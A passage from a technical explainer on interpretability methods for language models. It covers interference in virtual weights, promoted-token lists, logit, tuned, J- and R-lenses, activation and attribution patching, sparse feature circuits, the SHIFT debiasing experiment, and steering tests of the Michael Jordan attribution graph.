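Large virtual weights can be helpful, but they can also be interference. The largest weights for a feature that responds to Chinese text are helpful and connect it to fragments of Chinese characters. Another feature responds mostly to the ends of French words, but its largest weights connect it to Arabic script and are interference. Ranking by effectiveness moved the Arabic tokens down the list, but some harmful weights stayed near the top. Across the whole model, the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful,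 while those in the middle range were a mix of helpful and harmful.

Even real weights can mislead. One feature is active on line breaks in computer code, yet its largest positive weights come from token positions, suggesting that it tracks position in the text. A second input from position, which arrives through attention, almost exactly cancels the first, so their sum is nearly constant. Strong negative weights from other kinds of white space keep the feature off at those tokens, and attention supplies the evidence that the text is code. A list of only the largest positive weights would omit both the negative weights and the evidence from attention.

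Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss on new text by only about 0.01 nats per token, from 3.38. (A nat is the unit of loss when probabilities are measured with natural logarithms.) Removing the least effective 85% raised it by 0.07 and still left about 50 million weights, for a model with 2.9 million parameters. A better ranking would not help much, because almost half of the sampled weights were helpful on average, if only slightly. Under a looser standard, the researchers estimate that 2.4% of the weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness. That is about 8 million weights, which is still more than the number of parameters in the model.

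Turner and colleagues conclude that interference is only part of the difficulty. They suspect that tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units for a short description of this model, and that other units, perhaps ones that group tokens by language or part of speech, would need far fewer connections. No one has yet found such units, and making the full set of measurements on a model of ordinary size would require far too much computation.

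## Promoted and suppressed tokens

Weights from a feature to the logits are easier to interpret than weights between features, because each one ends at a word or part of a word. Researchers therefore often rely on them to decide what a feature does. They usually look at a dashboard, a page that shows texts on which the feature is active and two lists of tokens. In the dashboards of Ameisen and colleagues, the lists show the tokens that the feature most strongly promotes and those it most strongly suppresses.

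### From a decoder vector to a list of tokens

To produce both lists, researchers multiply the feature's decoder vector $d$ by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ and sort the result:

$$e = W_U\,d$$

The vector $e$ contains the feature's token effects, one number for each token in the vocabulary. Each unit of the feature's activation directly raises the logit of token $i$ by $e_i$, apart from the scale of the final normalization. For a CLT feature, which writes at several layers, $d$ is the sum of its decoder vectors.

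The promoted tokens have the highest values, and the suppressed tokens, which the feature actively pushes down, have the lowest. Tokens unrelated to the feature have values near zero, so they fall in the middle of the ranking, which dashboards leave out.

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) lists tokens promoted by SAE features in Gemma 2 9B. One feature in layer 27 promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled". Another promotes "trusted" and "Trust", but also "distrust" and "mistrust". The second list shows that the feature relates to trust, but not whether it favours trust or distrust.

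Calculating a feature's token effects requires no input text. Like other virtual weights, these effects are the same on every prompt, and they may be interference, as with the French feature whose largest weights led to Arabic script.

A list of the top ten tokens also doesn't show how far their values are from the rest. Even a random direction has ten highest values. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) measures this with kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values lie far from the rest. It compares neurons that earlier work had linked to a single concept with random neurons from the same layers. The median concept neuron had higher kurtosis than 90% of the random neurons in Llama 2 7B and 95% in OLMo 7B. High kurtosis is therefore some evidence that a direction represents a single concept, although these results come from neurons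 rather than learned features.

### Why a promoted token can lose probability

Suppose a model has three possible next tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0. The softmax function gives them probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. A feature then adds 1 to the first logit, 2 to the second and nothing to the third. The logits become 3, 3 and 0, and the probabilities become 49%, 49% and 2%. The feature promoted the first token, but that token's probability fell by 18 percentage points because the feature promoted the second token more.

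The general rule follows from the definition of softmax. If a feature adds $\delta_i$ to the logit of each token $i$, and $p_i$ is the token's probability beforehand, then

$$\log p_i' - \log p_i = \delta_i - \log \sum_j p_j\,e^{\delta_j}$$

where $p_i'$ is the new probability. The last term is the same for every token. In the example it is 1.31, so the first token's log-probability changes by 1 − 1.31 = −0.31, which multiplies its probability by 0.73. The second token's log-probability rises by 0.69, which doubles its probability.

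For small changes, the last term is close to $\sum_j p_j \delta_j$, the probability-weighted average of the logit changes. A token becomes more likely only if its own logit change is greater than this average. The average depends mostly on the likely tokens, which differ between prompts, so the same feature can make a word more likely on one prompt and less likely on another.

Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so a feature that adds −1, −2 and −2 to the three logits has the same effect as one that adds 1, 0 and 0. Both raise the first token's probability from 67% to 84%, although the first feature lowers every logit. The sign of a feature's effect on a token can therefore be interpreted only relative to its effects on other tokens.

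A large effect on a very unlikely token also changes little, as with the weight from "IN" to "utions" in the one-layer model. If a feature adds 5 to the logit of a token with a probability of one in a million and leaves the other logits unchanged, the token's probability rises only to about 148 in a million. A token halfway down the list may gain far more probability if it was already likely.

In the traced graph for the Michael Jordan prompt, the features for sports in general raise the logits of "basketball", "football" and other sports. The basketball features raise the logit of "basketball" and lower that of "football". Both effects widen the gap between the two logits, but a list of promoted tokens would show only the first.

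### Early layers

Token lists tend to be most informative in late layers, as Ameisen and colleagues note about their own dashboards. A feature in the last layer can affect the output only through the final normalization and the unembedding matrix, so the list covers almost everything it does. A feature in an early layer writes a vector that many later heads and MLPs take as input, and the list leaves out its effects through them.

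Liu and Deng measured how often the lists make sense at each layer. They counted a feature as token-coherent if its top ten tokens had similar spellings and similar embeddings, and its effects were concentrated on few tokens. About a quarter of the SAE features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B qualify. The exact share depends on the cutoffs, which they chose by inspection, but the pattern across layers changed little when they moved the cutoffs.

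In Llama 3.1 8B, the share rises from almost zero in the first layers to more than 50% in the last. In the Gemma models, it is high at both ends and lower in the middle, probably because Gemma uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into logits, while Llama has a separate matrix for each. An early Gemma feature that detects an input token can therefore have a clean list of output tokens. When Liu and Deng compared Llama's features with its input embeddings instead, they found many clear matches in the early layers and almost none in the late layers. A clean list in an early layer of Gemma may therefore show what the feature detects rather than what it will make the model write.

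They also tested the lists on running models. For 100 token-coherent features per layer, they set each feature to zero on the prompt where it was most active and recorded the change in the logit of its top token. The median change ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 across layers of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. It ranged from 0.02 to 0.13 for comparison features that were active at the same position and had decoder vectors of the same length. Clear lists therefore predict which logits will move, at least where the feature is strongly active. But the test leaves out most features, which have no clear list.

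### Effects missing from the lists

An early feature can strongly affect the output without contributing directly to any logit. In the Michael Jordan graph, much of the name's contribution passes through basketball features before reaching the output. Ameisen and colleagues tested the importance of indirect paths more generally by removing features and measuring the change in the model's output. The influence score, which includes indirect paths, predicted the size of the change significantly better than direct contributions alone.

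Some units affect the output mainly through normalization. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes entropy neurons, which write mostly in directions that the unembedding matrix maps to almost zero. Their token effects are close to zero, but they make the residual stream longer, so the final normalization divides everything else by a larger number. This makes the model less confident without favouring any token. For example, if that number doubles, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0. The tokens keep their order, but the top one falls from 67% to 51% and the last one rises from 9% to 19%.

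The study found such neurons in the last layers of GPT-2 small and Llama 2 7B. The neurons that wrote most strongly in the ignored directions also had the largest effects through normalization. An attribution graph would not show these effects either, because it holds the normalization scale fixed.

Other features change the model's attention. Liu and Deng multiplied each feature's decoder vector by the query and key matrices of the next layer's attention heads to calculate how much attention each feature would direct to every other. In all three of their models, some features at every depth would direct more than 95% of a head's attention to just ten others. Removing such a feature on a real prompt changed the head's attention far more than removing a comparison feature did, with a median ratio of at least 43. This establishes an effect on attention, but they did not measure what then happened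 to the output.

A feature can both steer attention and promote tokens. In the Gemma models, features with clear token lists tend to be less involved in attention, but the two groups overlap substantially. In Llama's early layers, features that clearly match input tokens can be more involved in attention than other features. A meaningless token list is therefore no reason to dismiss a feature, and even a clear list may describe only part of what the feature does.

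Later layers can also remove what earlier layers wrote. Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit of a token and a later head writes the opposite vector to free up the space. Their direct contributions are +3 and −3, so the heads appear to have strong, opposing effects on the answer, though possibly neither affects it. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) documents this kind of erasure in a four-layer model. It recommends testing prompts with different correct answers, since a spurious contribution should then average out, and checking direct contributions against activation patching. The evidence comes from one attention head in one small model, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

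A negative contribution may be part of a component's normal function. In 2023, McDougall and colleagues described a head in GPT-2 small that performs copy suppression. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to that earlier appearance and lowers the word's logit. This curbs the model's tendency to repeat words. In the sentence about Mary and John, the correct answer, "Mary", has already appeared, so the head lowers its logit.

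Across ordinary text, the head makes the model less overconfident about copying, although it looks like a mistake on that prompt alone. If researchers remove the components that predict the word, the head has less to suppress. This is one source of self-repair, where a model partly compensates for the loss of a component.

### Lenses for intermediate layers

Researchers also multiply the whole residual stream at a middle layer by the unembedding matrix, a method called the logit lens. This ranks tokens as if the model ended at that layer. The logit lens has the same weakness in early layers as the token lists, because it assumes that a direction means the same thing there as at the end.

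The tuned lens was an early attempt at a correction. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, trained a small translation step for every layer, while leaving the model itself unchanged:

$$\text{tuned}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

Training adjusts the tuned lens's matrix $A_\ell$ and constant vector $b_\ell$ to make its output match the model's final prediction. Belrose and colleagues found this lens more predictive and reliable than the logit lens in models of up to 20 billion parameters.

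A lens trained to predict the model's output, such as the tuned lens, may learn to guess it without showing how the model gets there. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues found this in Claude Sonnet 4.5 (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, 2026). Their prompt required the model to identify Mars and then give its colour. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the model onwards, with "Mars" only lower in its rankings. In the earliest layers, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from the constant $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input.

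Their alternative, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures how a small change to the stream at one layer alters the stream at the end. For each layer they calculate

$$\bar J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The average covers a thousand prompts, all positions $t$, and every position $t'$ from $t$ onwards. Unlike the Jacobian in an attribution graph, this one lets changes pass through the MLPs and affect attention patterns. The lens then gives

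$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(\bar J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

If $\bar J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. The same correction works for a single feature, where $W_U \bar J_\ell\,d$ estimates which tokens the feature promotes after later layers have processed it. Because $\bar J_\ell$ is an average, this estimate describes the feature's typical effect across many texts, and the effect on a given prompt can differ.

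On the Mars prompt, the J-lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also shows "Mars" and "red", but produces only word fragments below 58% of the model's depth. Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-lens, the logit lens and the tuned lens on six kinds of prompt, each with a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the input nor the predicted output. The J-lens ranked this concept highly more often than the other two on all six kinds. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two kinds and substantial on the other four, and the tuned lens came last.

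The researchers also tested whether the model uses the directions the lens finds. On questions like the Mars one, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate concept changed the output distribution about twice as much as removing the direction from either of the other lenses. In another experiment, they asked the model to think of a sport and name it. The J-lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. When they swapped the soccer direction for the rugby direction, the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

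The J-lens can show only concepts that fit in a single token, and its results in roughly the first third of the model are mostly noise. It is also the worst of the three at predicting the next token, which Gurnee and colleagues attribute to not training it to do so.

Reactions from outside Anthropic have been mixed. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which the company requested, accepts the main claims and calls the J-lens useful but limited. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the J-lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers tested. Using 150 text sequences instead of 30 made no difference. Too little data probably doesn't explain the failure, since ten prompts were enough for the J-lens to beat the other lenses on Sonnet 4.5. Model size may matter more.

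Results for a later variant fit that explanation. *R-Lens* is based on the hypothesis that errors build up as the gradient travels back through many layers. It keeps the J-lens formula but simplifies the gradient calculation. It treats the normalization scale as a constant, as in attribution graphs, and does the same with the nonlinear factor in each MLP unit. Where an MLP multiplies two signals, each signal gets half the credit.

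The R-lens had no advantage over the J-lens in the smallest models tested, but its lead grew with model size and was largest in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. On the prompt "The athlete Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the R-lens showed "basketball" at the name "Jordan" in layer 4, while the J-lens did not show it until layer 20. Because the R-lens found a relevant token that early, the noise that the J-lens produces in early layers is at least partly a fault of the method.

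In a test on 30 questions, removing the R-lens directions from all layers also reduced accuracy more than removing the J-lens or logit-lens directions. Removing directions from only the first half of the layers gave the same result, except in two smaller models.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe the latest version, the J++ lens, in a short progress report in *Circuits Updates*. The J-lens gives all positions in a text equal weight, even though some produce very noisy gradients. The J++ lens sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, calculates a Jacobian for each cluster, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights that mostly discard the bad clusters. It also adopts the R-lens gradient and filters out spurious tokens at the end. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that it finds intermediate concepts more reliably than either predecessor. Because it combines several changes, that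 overall result does not show how much each contributes. Filtering, for example, can make a token list easier to read even if the lens has not found a better direction.

*Query Lens* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to individual features. It lists the inputs that activate a feature and the outputs the feature promotes, and includes effects that pass through later parts of the model.

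### Labels from inputs and labels from outputs

Researchers rarely work with raw lists for long before giving each feature a short label. In most automated systems, another language model writes the label after reading texts on which the feature is strongly active. The label therefore describes what triggers the feature and may be wrong about what the feature does.

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) had a language model label features from three sources of evidence and compared the sources. The first was the usual set of activating texts, and the second was the list of promoted and suppressed tokens. For the third, they raised the feature to a high value on 32 random prompts and recorded which logits changed most. Unlike the token list, this includes effects through later layers.

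They then tested every label in two ways. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to the label and five that should not. The label passed if the first group produced the higher average activation. In the output test, they generated text while strengthening the feature, and did the same for two random features. Another language model had to pick the set of texts that matched the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

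The study covered more than 9,000 SAE features from three models and 2,560 neurons from a fourth. Labels based on activating texts scored higher on the input test, and the two kinds of output-based label scored higher on the output test. The largest gaps were 15 to 30 percentage points. Labels that combined all three sources generally scored highest on both tests. Labels from token lists scored poorly on the output test in early layers and improved with depth, which agrees with the pattern Liu and Deng found.

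The input test is lenient, because a label passes even if the feature's activation is only slightly higher on the activating sentences than on the others. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also describe the output test as fairly noisy. But each kind of label did better on the test that matched its source, and the pattern held across several models, so the two kinds probably capture different information.

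One of their features is active on sentences about business and competition, and it promotes words to do with war. It helps the model write phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither the activating texts nor the promoted tokens fully show on their own. The researchers compared labels based on activating texts with labels based on token lists for 100 features whose labels had passed both tests. In 41 cases the labels were similar, in 23 they complemented each other in this way, and in 23 the label from the token list was a broader version of the label from the activating texts. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear relation.

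Token lists also helped activate dead features, which are features that no text in a dataset activates. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built prompts from the listed tokens and from the output-based labels, and activated 62% of the dead features they tested from the residual stream but only 9% of those from MLP layers. Most of the features they activated needed only a start-of-text marker and one listed token, so many of them probably seemed dead only because the dataset lacked text that activates them.

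A nearly correct label can also fail. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that responds to the expression "under someone's belt" but was labelled "belt". Most sentences a language model would write about belts do not activate it. A test on existing text could miss this error, because the texts that activate the feature most strongly contain the word "belt". *FADE* therefore scores labels on four measures: whether sentences written from the label activate the feature, whether texts that match the label activate it more than others, whether unrelated texts also activate it, and whether strengthening it makes the model write about the labelled concept.

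Ameisen and colleagues, who mostly labelled features by hand, gave many features in Claude 3.5 Haiku labels of the form "say X", meaning that the feature promotes the token X. To check how general such features are, they wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all twelve. Every candidate was active on only some of the prompts, and features from larger cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) tended to be even less general. This is feature splitting, in which a dictionary divides one concept among several narrow features. The label "say during" correctly describes what such a feature promotes, but a reader could wrongly infer that the feature is active whenever the model is about to write the word.

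The other failure involved a feature that is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. The feature promotes numbers ending in 5. The researchers first thought it represented any sum ending in 5, because such numbers kept following in the texts where it was active. But it is not active for 7 + 8, which also ends in 5. The researchers could not have used the list of promoted tokens to distinguish these two kinds of feature, since both promote numbers ending in 5.

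The two kinds of feature belong to different steps of the circuit. A feature cannot respond to exactly the pairs of digits with a given sum if it only adds up separate inputs from the two digits and applies a threshold. If it were active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it would also have to be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because those two pairs contain the same four digits and so provide the same total input. The model therefore first needs features for particular pairs of digits, which then feed into features for the sum. With the wrong label, the graph would appear to show the model reaching the last digit of the answer one step too early.

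Ameisen and colleagues could get the label right because addition has a small, complete set of cases. They ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted where each feature was active. No such complete set of prompts exists for features about behaviors such as refusing a request.

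## Patching and steering: testing what a feature causes

Researchers compute edge weights and token lists from the model's weights and recorded activations, so these cannot show what the model would have done if a feature had been different. To find out, researchers change the feature while the model runs and measure the effect on the output.

### Clean, corrupted and patched runs

Activation patching replaces an internal activation with its value from another input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Colosseum prompt (the clean run) and the Louvre prompt (the corrupted run) and saves the activations. The researcher then runs the model on one of the prompts again (the patched run), overwrites a chosen activation with its value from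 the other prompt, and lets the model compute everything after that point as usual. If overwriting the output of one MLP layer on the Colosseum prompt moves the answer from "Rome" towards "Paris", that layer carries information about the landmark.

The test finds only components that respond differently to the two prompts. A corrupted prompt in Italian, "Il Colosseo è dentro", would locate the parts that track which language the prompt is in, and changing "in the city of" to "in the country of" would locate the parts that select which fact to recall.

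The patch can go in either direction. Noising puts a corrupted value into the clean run, and if the right answer disappears, the clean value was necessary. Denoising puts a clean value into the corrupted run, and if the right answer comes back, the clean value was sufficient to restore it.

Heimersheim and Nanda use an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" to show how much the results of noising and denoising can differ. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron responds to the two words together and raises the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompts consist of random words. Noising the head, the neuron or either word breaks the behaviour, so this test finds the whole circuit. Denoising the head has no effect because "Peace" is still missing. Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, because its clean value already contains the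 result of every earlier step. A component that passes the denoising test may therefore be the last of many steps, and the test does not identify the earlier ones.

Neither test shows the path an effect takes through the model. A component might act on the output through a second component, or it might act directly while the second one amplifies the signal. Ordinary patching gives the same result in both cases. Path patching can distinguish these cases because it lets the changed value reach only one chosen later component.

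Researchers also have to choose a metric. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one, since components add to logits directly. A component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the token's probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the token's initial probability. But in denoising experiments, the corrupted model usually gives the wrong answer a high probability, so a patch that merely damages the model lowers that answer's logit and looks like a partial recovery. Researchers can detect this by checking the two logits separately.

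### Zero, the average, or another prompt

Researchers can also set the activation to zero (zero ablation) or to its average over a dataset (mean ablation), instead of replacing it with a value from a second prompt. The choice of replacement value can completely change the result.

Suppose a feature for sport has an activation of 3 on the Michael Jordan prompt, and each unit adds 2 to the logit difference between "basketball" and some word unrelated to sport. Setting the feature to zero lowers the difference by 6. If the feature's average over the dataset is 1, setting it to the average lowers the difference by 4. If the feature is also at 3 when the prompt names a baseball player instead, patching in that value changes nothing. The three results are consistent because each compares the prompt with a different alternative: no sport at all, typical text, and another athlete.

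Heimersheim and Nanda generally recommend the second prompt, because it isolates one difference and tends to keep activations closer to values the model normally produces. But patching between two prompts can't detect the effect of anything they share. For example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" will not find whatever makes the model name a country.

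One objection to zero ablation is that zero has no special meaning for most activations. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, also treats zero ablation as taking the model outside its normal range. The objection is weaker for learned features, which are already at zero on most inputs. Still, setting every basketball feature to zero on a prompt about Michael Jordan may produce a combination that never otherwise occurs in the model.

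### Attribution patching and redundant causes

Patching features one at a time is slow, because each needs its own run of the model. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the exact effect of patching a node $a$ on a measure $m$ as

$$\text{IE}(a) = m\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \text{do}(a = a_{\text{patch}})\big) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

where "do" means that the researcher sets the node to this value, and IE stands for indirect effect. If $m$ is smooth, a first-order Taylor expansion around the clean value gives

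$$m(a_{\text{patch}}) \approx m(a_{\text{clean}}) + \nabla_a m\big|_{a_{\text{clean}}} \cdot (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

Subtracting $m(a_{\text{clean}})$ from both sides leaves the estimate:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}(a) = \nabla_a m\big|_{a_{\text{clean}}} \cdot (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

Attribution patching multiplies the change in a feature's activation by the gradient. If a feature falls from 2 to 0 and the gradient is 1.5, the estimated effect is −3. Two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for every node at once. The formula resembles direct attribution, but the gradient passes through later MLPs and attention patterns, so the estimate includes indirect effects.

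The estimate assumes that the output responds to the full change at the same rate as to a tiny one. Suppose the output is

$$y = \min(f_1 + f_2,\, 1)$$

and both features are at 1. Their sum is 2, so the output is 1 and a small change to either feature leaves it there. Both gradients are zero, and attribution patching gives each feature a score of zero. Exact patching does no better in this case: with one feature at zero the sum is still 1, and so is the output. Yet with both features at zero, the output is zero. The two features together account for everything, and testing them one by one finds neither.

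Integrated gradients addresses the problem by averaging the gradient over the whole way from the patched value to the clean one:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}_{\text{ig}}(a) = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\alpha} \nabla_a m\big|_{\alpha a_{\text{clean}} + (1-\alpha)a_{\text{patch}}}\right) \cdot (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

Marks and colleagues use ten evenly spaced values of $\alpha$. In the example, let both features rise together from 0 to 1, so that $y = \min(2\alpha, 1)$. The gradient for each feature is 1 until $\alpha$ reaches 0.5 and 0 after that. Its average is 0.5, so each feature gets half the credit, and the two halves add up to the output. This result depends on the features moving together. If $f_1$ rises alone while $f_2$ stays at 1, the sum never drops below 1, and $f_1$ again scores zero however many points the researcher averages.

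Now take the opposite kind of circuit, $y = \max(f_1 + f_2 - 1,\, 0)$, which needs both features. With both at 1, the output is again 1. These are the sizes of the effects that each method assigns to one feature:

| Test of one feature | Either is enough: $\min(f_1+f_2, 1)$ | Both needed: $\max(f_1+f_2-1, 0)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Noising (set it to 0, other at 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Denoising (set it to 1, other at 0) | 1 | 0 |
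| Attribution patching from the clean run | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, both moving together | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Integrated gradients gives each feature a score of 0.5 both in the circuit where either feature is sufficient and in the circuit where both are necessary. The scores identify both features as contributing causes but do not distinguish the two circuits. A statement that a feature "matters" for an output is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the test that supports it.

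### Sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues used these estimates to build circuits out of SAE features in Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. Wherever they had an SAE, they wrote the activation as the sum of the SAE's features and an error term. This leaves the model's output unchanged but makes each feature and error term at each token a node that they can patch.

Their main test was subject-verb agreement. Each pair of prompts differs only in whether the subject is singular or plural, as in "The girl that the teacher sees" and "The girls that the teacher sees". The measure $m$ is the difference in log-probability between the two forms of the verb, "has" and "have". They scored each node by its estimated effect on $m$, averaged the scores over many pairs, and kept the nodes whose average exceeded a threshold in absolute value. Simple attribution patching was accurate for most nodes but underestimated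 effects in the earliest layers, so they used integrated gradients.

Edges get a score as well. For an edge from node $u$ to a later node $d$, it is

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}(u \to d) = \nabla_d m \;\cdot\; \nabla_{u,\text{stop}}\, d \;\cdot\; (u_{\text{patch}} - u_{\text{clean}})$$

The middle factor is how much $d$ changes per unit of $u$ when all nodes between them are held constant. If $u$ falls by 2, each unit of $u$ raises $d$ by 0.5, and each unit of $d$ raises $m$ by 3, the edge scores −3. A second threshold removes weak edges. This score measures only the part of the connection that affects the output, unlike an edge weight in an attribution graph.

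To evaluate a circuit $C$, they set every node outside it to its average over the dataset at that token position, and compared the result with the full model $M$ and with an empty circuit, in which every node is at its average:

$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

This is circuit faithfulness, and its ideal value is 1. Completeness is the same score for everything outside the circuit, $F(M \setminus C)$, and its ideal value is 0. A model that computes $\min(f_1+f_2, 1)$ shows why both are useful. If each feature's average is zero, a circuit with only $f_1$ has a faithfulness of 1. But the rest of the model, which contains $f_2$, also scores 1, which shows that the circuit is incomplete.

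Components that work against the right answer can distort faithfulness scores. If some components add 4 to the logit difference and others subtract 2, the total is 2. A circuit with half of the helpful components and none of the harmful ones also reaches 2, so it gets a perfect score. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem. Faithfulness scores also vary with the ablation method.

On held-out sentences, small feature circuits accounted for far more of the models' behaviour than neuron circuits of the same size. In Gemma, about 500 feature nodes accounted for most of the behaviour, while it took around 50,000 neurons to account for half. The gap was smaller in Pythia, at about 100 feature nodes against 1,500 neurons. Removing a few nodes from the feature circuits eliminated the model's performance on the task, while the same result required removing hundreds of neurons in Pythia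 and thousands in Gemma.

The comparison somewhat favors features, because one error node can contain a whole vector of unexplained activity. Removing the error nodes from the residual stream badly disrupted the model. Marks and colleagues also left the first third of each circuit out of the evaluation, because early nodes respond to particular words and the held-out sentences used different ones.

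The circuits they interpreted in detail were much less faithful. To keep the number of features manageable, they raised the threshold until faithfulness was just above 0.2. For agreement across a relative clause, the resulting circuits had 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma, both with a faithfulness of 0.21.

In these circuits, some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and feed into features that promote matching verbs. Other features detect where the relative clause begins and ends, which helps carry the subject's number to the end of the clause. Gemma also has features that stay active throughout a singular or plural noun phrase. This account is plausible. The circuits for agreement across a prepositional phrase ("The secretaries near the cars") share more than 85% of their features with the relative-clause circuits.

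But a score of 0.21 means the circuit alone recovers only about a fifth of the behaviour. Suppose the full model has a log-probability difference of 3, which makes the right verb 20 times as likely as the wrong one, and the difference is zero when every node is set to its average. The circuit's difference is then 0.63, which makes the right verb less than twice as likely. The score can't show whether the nodes below the threshold are weaker versions of the same features, in which case the account is right but the list is too short, or whether they work in some other way.

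Marks and colleagues also automated the method by grouping text that Pythia predicts in similar ways and finding a circuit for each group. This produced thousands of circuits, most of which nobody has checked. One group contained sentences in which the next word is "to", as in "asked to" and "direct the user to". Its circuit contained two mechanisms, one for words that "to" can follow directly and one for objects such as "the user". What looks like one behaviour can have several causes, and averaging effects over many prompts may merge them.

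### Removing an unwanted cue

A stricter test of a circuit is whether someone can use it to change the model predictably. Marks and colleagues tried this with SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), in which a person inspects the features in a classifier's circuit and removes those they judge irrelevant to the task.

Marks et al. (2024) trained classifiers on the activations of Pythia and Gemma to tell biographies of professors from biographies of nurses. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label just as well as profession did. They then traced a circuit for each classifier, with 67 features in Pythia and 46 in Gemma. After looking at the texts that activated each feature and the tokens it promoted, they judged 55 of the Pythia features and 43 of the Gemma features irrelevant to profession and set these to zero.

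The test data had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, for whichever of the four groups each classifier handled worst:

| Classifier | Pythia-70M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| Same number of random features removed | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| Features removed by human judgement (SHIFT) | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT, then retrained on the biased data | 89.0 | 92.9 |
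| Features removed with the help of balanced data | 62.9 | 56.7 |
| Neurons removed with the help of balanced data | 41.5 | 5.6 |
| New classifier built on 20 keywords | 67.7 | 86.7 |
| Trained on balanced data from the start | 91.9 | 93.1 |

Removing random features had no effect, so SHIFT did not work simply by damaging the model. After the edit, the classifiers' answers matched gender only slightly more often than chance. This remained true after retraining on the biased data, which mainly restored their ability to recognize professions. In Gemma, most of the improvement in recognizing professions came from retraining.

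This is good evidence that the removed features carried the classifiers' information about gender, but weaker evidence for the method in general. Shi and colleagues point out that the study covers one dataset and one cue, and that the person choosing the features knew the task. The study also did not try the obvious alternative of training a single direction to detect gender and removing that. SHIFT does not test the edges in the circuit either. The edit depends only on which features are in the list, so it would have worked equally well if every edge between them had been wrong.

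### Steering the Michael Jordan graph

Ameisen and colleagues use steering to test the edges of an attribution graph. They change one supernode in the original model and check whether the other supernodes and the output change as the graph predicts. As in the acronym example, they usually set each feature to the negative of its value, hold the attention patterns fixed, and choose the range of layers with the largest effect on the output.

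Ameisen and colleagues need to patch a range of layers because a CLT feature writes to many of them. In their method, called constrained patching, they calculate the changed MLP outputs for the whole range in advance and force the MLPs to produce them. MLPs after the range respond normally. Adding the changed vector at every layer could count one effect twice, since what the feature writes at layer 2 may already cause some of what it writes at layer 3.

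Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that steering with attention frozen is "nearly forced" to confirm a direct edge. If feature A has a direct edge to feature B, changing A's vector alters B's input by an amount that follows from the weights. Steering is informative when it tests whether the change in B then has the predicted effect on a later feature C and on the output.

In the Michael Jordan graph, one path runs from "plays" and "sport" through the general sports features, and the other runs from the name through the basketball features. If the graph is right, suppressing the start of either path should reduce the logit of "basketball" but have little effect on the other path.

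As predicted, suppressing either the "sport" or the "Michael Jordan" supernode had a large effect on the logit and a comparatively small effect on the other supernode. Suppressing the basketball features in the middle of the second path also had a large effect on the logit. These results make it hard to argue that the answer depends on the name alone. How much more they show depends on the choices made in designing the experiments.

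The "Michael Jordan" supernode groups a feature for the full name with features for "Michael", other celebrities, and unrelated things. One of its features is more active on the word "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan". Steering the whole group shows that something in it matters, but not that the feature for the full name does.

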